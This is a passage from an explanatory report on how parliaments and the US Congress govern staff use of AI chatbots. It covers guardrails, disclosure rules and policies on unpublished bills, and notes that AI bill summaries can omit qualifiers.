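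The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, issued its own guidelines a few months before the IPU. It describes them as the first for parliaments (Westminster Foundation for Democracy, 2024), and they also cover oversight, system design and training.

In April 2024, the Committee on House Administration set out five general guardrails for AI use in the US House, including human oversight, testing and disclosure, according to FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House*. CDO Magazine reports that the testing guardrail calls for evaluating a tool's reliability before deployment and monitoring it afterward. A House-wide AI policy followed that September. It lets staff propose tools and establishes methods for evaluating them, according to the Committee's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). But a secure, well-tested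 chatbot can still drop a qualifier, so approving the tool doesn't replace checking each summary.

In spring 2024, the Committee on House Administration reported that House members didn't have to disclose AI-generated information under the standards for official communications to constituents. The commission responsible for those standards had approved a review. A disclosure would have let readers know that a chatbot had worked on the summary of Representative Luna's amendment, but not that the summary left out two of the amendment's limits.

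According to 404 Media, the memo approving chatbots for the Senate says Copilot can help with routine tasks, including "summarizing information." Individual members decide much of the rest. An interview published by AEI, a Washington think tank, describes some offices that have fully adopted AI and others that ban it. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for offices that want written rules, lists unpublished draft legislation among the material staff shouldn't put into these tools. Under this rule, staff couldn't use a chatbot to check a summary of an unpublished bill, but they could still work through the cases by hand.

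Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors in bill summaries. The Congressional Research Service's trial measured how many AI summaries met its standards, but not how many faulty ones an ordinary congressional office would have caught before publishing them.
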